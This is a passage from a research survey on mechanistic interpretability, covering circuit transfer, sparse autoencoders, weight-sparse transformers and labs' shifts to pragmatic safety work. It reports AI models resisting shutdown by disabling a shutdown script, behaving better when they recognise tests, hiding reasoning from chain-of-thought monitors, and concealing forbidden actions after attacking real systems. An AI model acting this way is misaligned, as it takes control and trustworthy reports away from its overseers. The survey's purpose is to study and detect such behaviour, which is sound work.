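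Learned features seem to transfer better. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on two one-layer transformers with different seeds and found that the two models' features were more similar to each other than to their own model's neurons. This is encouraging for reusing feature labels across models, but dictionaries also differ between training runs on the same model. If a feature is missing from the second model's dictionary, the model may lack it or the dictionary may have failed to capture it.

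Models can also be similar overall when their parts differ. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how different kinds of token affect a model's components. The maps looked very similar across four training seeds, although one structure, related to spaces in the text, developed differently in two of them. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that performed a particular function sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. In that case, a researcher could reuse the description of the algorithm but would have to find the heads again.

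### Two ways to add on a clock

Sometimes the algorithm differs too. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers had found that a small transformer solved such problems by placing numbers on a circle and adding their angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the clock algorithm and reports that similar networks often use another one.

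In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees. The midpoint for 1 + 1, which also makes 2, lies at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this line, so the network can determine the answer from the line, or pizza slice, that contains the midpoint.

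The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For 10 + 4, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. Networks often compensate by running several copies of the pizza algorithm at once, each with the numbers arranged differently around its circle.

Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can cause a sharp switch between the two algorithms. A researcher who found the clock algorithm in one network could therefore be wrong to assume that another network uses it, even if the two have nearly the same design and give identical answers.

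*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more general method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only hour from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4 is 2. The networks do an approximate version of this. In one pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, one group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart, other groups respond to numbers at different spacings, and the groups together single out the answer.

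So whether the networks count as learning the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The general description is a useful starting hypothesis for a new network, but it isn't enough to predict what an intervention on a particular neuron will do.

### Other inputs to the same model

A circuit may not even generalize to other prompts in the same model. In 2024, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso searched for inputs on which three published circuits behaved least like the full models. The circuits for finding the indirect object and for completing Python documentation failed on some ordinary examples of their own tasks.

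One reason may be that the indirect-object task has no single circuit, as *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) concludes. The study traced a circuit for every indirect-object prompt that each of three models answered correctly, and the circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt. They fell into a small number of groups, however, so researchers might need to explain only one circuit per group.

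Attribution graphs have this limit because each one covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare them to a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. There is evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. Graphs of the same task instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits, like entries in a lookup table, because the transcoder preserves the information but breaks up its geometry.

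Features can also be narrower than their labels. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve, so labelling any of them "say 'during'" would have been wrong. Larger transcoders had narrower features, so using a larger one can make results harder to generalise.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features in English, French and Chinese, and the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. If larger models tend to represent ideas more generally, some findings may transfer better in them.

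Unusual inputs such as the scrambled malware request remain difficult, though a safety team would want to understand them. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to label graphs. Its evidence comes only from short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, and it makes no immediate claim about adversarial prompts or long reasoning.

Long reasoning is hard to analyze because each graph explains only one output token. If a model writes 2,000 tokens before it answers and each graph takes one to two hours to read, reading them all would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the graphs fit together. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) instead traces selected tokens and combines the results into one graph per sentence. This saves much of the work but can miss a decision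 made at an unselected token.

### Letting language models do the reading

Automation began in 2023, when Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label single neurons. Few of its descriptions predicted a neuron's activations well. In 2026, agents described neurons in a Qwen model, and a judge could nearly always use their descriptions to pick out the text that activated the neuron. The second test is much easier, so we can't tell from these two results how much the descriptions improved.

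The newer agents also design experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, which proposes what a feature means, tests the idea and revises it. The agent records each test and result so that a person can check how it reached its conclusion.

Other systems work on whole graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features with similar roles, which researchers otherwise do by hand. *ADAG* (2026) also describes the groups, using Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise what activates each one and what it does. It traces Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that include naming state capitals and giving harmful medical advice, and repeats some of its analyses on Qwen3 32B, which is closer to Chinchilla's size than most models in this work.

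Agents are less reliable when nobody tells them where to look. In 2025, Anthropic tested an agent on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13% of its investigations, and a version that combined the findings of many investigations found it 42% of the time.

Measuring an agent's success is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Its conclusions can be compared with those of human experts, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that apparent agreement can hide serious problems. An agent asked about the indirect-object circuit may be repeating what it has read, since the original paper appeared in 2022. The human account is also incomplete, so an agent could be scored lower for finding something new.

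The study proposes a test that needs no human answer and checks whether components with the same role are interchangeable. For example, if an agent assigns two attention heads the same role, swapping them should have little effect. The test can expose a bad grouping, but it could miss a wrong description of heads that are interchangeable.

Barez and colleagues worry most about mistakes that spread. A human team with several members may notice that one of them has misunderstood something, whereas an automated system can repeat the same error for every feature. Its reports can also look thorough enough to discourage checking, especially if it leaves out negative results. And if developers use those reports to improve the next model, which then does the interpreting, errors could reinforce themselves. They propose five layers of protection:

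- Human experts check a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the system has flagged or already verified.
- The system explains the same feature several times with different settings or models, and tests some explanations by intervening on the feature.
- Auditors plant features designed to fool the system and see whether it notices.
- The system states its confidence, and researchers measure its error rate on features that people already understand.
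- Regulators treat automated explanations as weak evidence until people or causal tests have confirmed them, and ask for a new analysis when the model changes.

These are proposals, and the first would still require a lot of human work. A 5% sample of Transluce's 458,752 neuron descriptions is almost 23,000, and at five minutes each, checking them would take one person about a year. Barez and colleagues also suggest that people check mainly the features whose descriptions mention something relevant to safety. That would be quicker, but it relies on the automated descriptions to identify dangerous features.

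## Whether to aim for complete understanding or for useful results

Nobody can interpret everything in a large model, so researchers have to decide what they want from the part they do interpret. Some still hope to explain the whole network and treat each circuit as a step towards that. Others want to solve a particular problem, such as detecting dishonest answers, and accept that most of the network will remain unexplained. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards solving particular problems since 2025. Some of the strongest recent work towards a complete explanation comes from OpenAI.

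### The case for explaining everything

The original plan was complete understanding. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described Anthropic's research as laying a foundation for more ambitious work, mainly by trying to solve superposition. Complete understanding was attractive for safety because someone who understood every mechanism in a model could rule out a dangerous one. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls the hope of being able to say for sure that a model contained no deception.

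Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but people can influence the order in which they build things. He wants interpretability to mature before models become too powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. A method could meet that goal without explaining the whole model.

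Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which he presents as his personal opinion. His first argument is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer can add print statements and rerun the program, learning a little each time, or open a debugger and see at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a mechanistic account would, like the debugger, show which explanation is right when two predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may or may not be scheming.

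His second argument is that future systems will probably differ from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of telling when it will stop working.

Gao also argues that the ambitious programme has a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones simulated from its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve.

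One reader objected that the goal is unattainable because an AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The reader argued that looking up only the details needed for one question doesn't help, since the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong. The reader also saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than other methods.

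### Transformers trained to be readable

Gao's optimism is based on work that changes the model instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survived, so each neuron had only a few connections, which limited the model's ability to spread a concept over many neurons.

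They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when they held every node outside it at its average activation over the training text. The nodes were single neurons and single channels, much finer units than attention heads. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance on its task.

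The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote, copies its type and raises the logit of the matching quote.

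Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly.

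This account predicts two mistakes. If the nested list grew to 20 tokens, its average would fall to 0.1 and the model would treat it as flat. If a comment before a flat list contained a stray open bracket, the average would rise and the model would treat the list as nested. Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

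Gao's post contrasts these circuits with the one for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, which has 26 heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLPs unexplained. His team's circuits use half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours that he considers about as complex. However, GPT-2 Small was an existing model, while OpenAI trained these models to have simple circuits. The researchers had also picked the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these seemed simple, and each took about a day's work.

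The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Setting more of a fixed-size model's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

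They hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

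A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation based on one task may not cover its role in other tasks.

### How sparse autoencoders did on practical tasks

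Sparse autoencoders were the main hope for decomposing existing models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these autoencoders help detect that a user intends harm, a task that matters outside interpretability. They expected a probe built from a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

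The experiment used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and another 3,850 of a different kind, drawn from other sources. These 3,850 included jailbreaks (additions meant to get round a model's safeguards) absent from the training prompts, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

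| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the whole activation | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit even the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. The autoencoder also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. With the improved autoencoder, the difference was 0.039.

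Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the dictionary had missed the concept of "harmful intent" or whether harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts. The linear probe was also already almost perfect on this task, which left little room for autoencoders to improve on it. The result is good evidence that autoencoders were unnecessary for this task, but weaker evidence about harder ones.

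The autoencoder did reveal a flaw in the data. One of its features responded to question marks and was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed such clues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar flaws with simpler methods, such as reading the text that a linear probe scores highest.

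They also compared probes on many datasets, and autoencoders rarely performed best. The exceptions were datasets with many wrong labels or, possibly, very little data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than the team's earlier ones. The two studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. A separate study at Anthropic found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, where taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt helped.

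AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, tests steering as well as detection. The steering task is to make Gemma 2 models include a chosen concept in their answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and autoencoders were not competitive. For detecting concepts, simple methods did best, such as the difference between average activations with and without the concept. These results concern dictionary features, not neurons, and neurons did much better at steering in a later study by Shone and Dunlap.

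Nanda concludes from this experience that autoencoders are good for suggesting possibilities when researchers don't know what is going on in a model. Linear probes and steering vectors do better, in his view, when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. His team stopped prioritizing autoencoder research but kept the method for exploration.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

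Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a broader change in the team's approach. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and concluded that it had learned little about whether autoencoders were useful. It now starts with a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star, and then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. For example, researchers who want to uncover hidden goals in future systems can train a model to have a hidden goal, then ask colleagues who don't know what it is to find it.

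A proxy task can also test understanding. In one project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. They suspected that the base model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

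Google DeepMind recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning. It advises researchers to review open-ended projects after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and to drop them if they can't find a task that confirms what they think they have learned. It holds work on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because the findings may not carry over to current systems.

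The team gives several reasons for doubting that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a whole model:

- Autoencoders still make significant errors, with no sign that the errors will disappear.
- Self-repair makes the results of ablations hard to interpret.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which adds to what researchers have to explain.
- Models designed to be interpretable remain too expensive at the largest sizes.

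It still describes complete reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", and its argument is about where an additional researcher would do the most good. Wiblin goes further in introducing an interview with Nanda, calling the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

The change drew several objections. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind researchers accept that open-ended work may produce the most important insights, but think that too many people in the field already prefer it.

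*Balancing Rigor and Utility* asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal. In DeepMind's own example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The recommended remedy is to keep looking for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility* points out that this recommendation doesn't specify when or how to look, or who should do it.

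*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that comparison with simple methods favours whatever improves a score, even if it explains nothing. That is a risk for research whose benefits come late, but the argument is less convincing for methods that have had years to prove useful, such as autoencoders.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* looks for a middle way between DeepMind's proposal and Gao's. It accompanies work on Predictive Concept Decoders. In these, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses only that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. Training rewards correct predictions, so researchers have a practical measure of success without choosing a separate task for each problem.

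### What internal evidence added in three cases

DeepMind most often uses an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team compared Sonnet's activations on two prompts, one saying that it was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations, Sonnet was less likely to treat the situation as a test, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Anthropic still released the model, but could no longer take the 0% at face value.

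Reading Sonnet's output would have shown when it mentioned being tested, but not what it would have done otherwise. More realistic tests might have worked, but Sonnet could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most easy ways of producing them. More elaborate methods were unnecessary, since autoencoder features did no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts. The researchers needed access to the activations, but they did not need to know how Sonnet recognised a test.

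The 8% does not directly measure how Sonnet behaves in ordinary use. The vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so cause some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind considers this unlikely but says researchers should check for it.

The project also supports the case for research driven by curiosity. According to Google DeepMind, it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey's team finds that objective tasks help to confirm a result but are not particularly helpful for finding one.

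In DeepMind's own case, reading the model's reasoning was enough to explain its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told, while solving maths problems, that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after the user had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that the cause was confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. A circuit study would have taken far more work and might have added little. But the explanation may not hold for every model, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted after the same clarification.

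Audits for hidden goals fall between these cases. In an earlier exercise, auditors could search the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious. DeepMind notes that some successful approaches therefore amounted to an elaborate text search. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a harder version, in which AI agents had to find the cause of the same model's misbehaviour. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders did better than those without them, and could succeed without access to the training data responsible. In that setting they could not use the simplest alternative, searching the data, although developers auditing their own models would normally have it.

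### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, but often at a more general level than individual components.

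One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings weaken the lesson of the Gemini case, because reading the chain of thought works only if the relevant steps appear in it.

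Another reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. They also have to explain the cause in terms the public can understand. Lindsey adds that developers increasingly need to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

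These reasons show that demand for internal evidence is growing, but not that current methods can provide it reliably. Natural language autoencoders, for instance, still generate false claims about a model's input text. The change also doesn't prove that complete understanding is impossible, because a company with urgent problems could sensibly postpone that goal even if it expected to reach it.

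### The sceptics and the replies to them

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that complex systems such as the weather or the brain have properties that people can't usefully explain by following every part. A model made of billions of numbers may likewise have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough to understand. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons.

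Chris Potts of Stanford replies to this kind of argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. Researchers can indeed record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, which biologists can't do. But a weather simulation is also closed and deterministic, and that doesn't give it a short explanation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

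The objection is weaker against partial explanations. Lindsey's team used a single direction for a broad concept to change how Sonnet behaved in tests. This is close to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Toward Transparent AI*, has made a different criticism since 2023. He argues that researchers should judge interpretability tools as engineers would, by whether they help with real problems and do better than the alternatives. DeepMind credits him as one of the people who made this case before its own team did. In a comment on DeepMind's announcement, a long-standing sceptic who had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

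*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the charge that the field has produced little of use by listing several improvements that came from studying models' internals. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for examining an image classifier to design a better one. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. These improvements are useful, but they mostly made models more capable, so they don't show that interpretability makes models safer.

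Applying Casper's standard also requires a fair comparison. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a known problem, so it is a fair comparison when the task is to detect harmful requests. It can't replace a method for finding problems that nobody has thought of. A fairer comparison for such a method is a person who spends the same time reading outputs or searching the training data.

### Six research orientations

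The choice is wider than ambitious or pragmatic. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. The table describes each one, along with a difficulty that is apparent from research in the field:

| Orientation | What researchers try to do | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems and measure progress on proxy tasks | Success on the proxy may not carry over to the real problem |
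| Ambitious | Explain a model's mechanisms completely | The most complete results come from small or specially trained models |
| Developmental | Follow how a model's mechanisms form as it learns | Researchers need copies of the model saved during training |
| Across time | Find the causes of a model's behaviour, for example in its training | The evidence may be in data that developers don't share |
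| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | Someone must check the reports independently |
| Automated | Use AI systems to do more of the analysis | The same mistake can affect thousands of explanations |

One investigation can draw on several of these. For example, researchers started with a practical problem, that Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, then used a language model's descriptions of activations and traced the cause to the training data.
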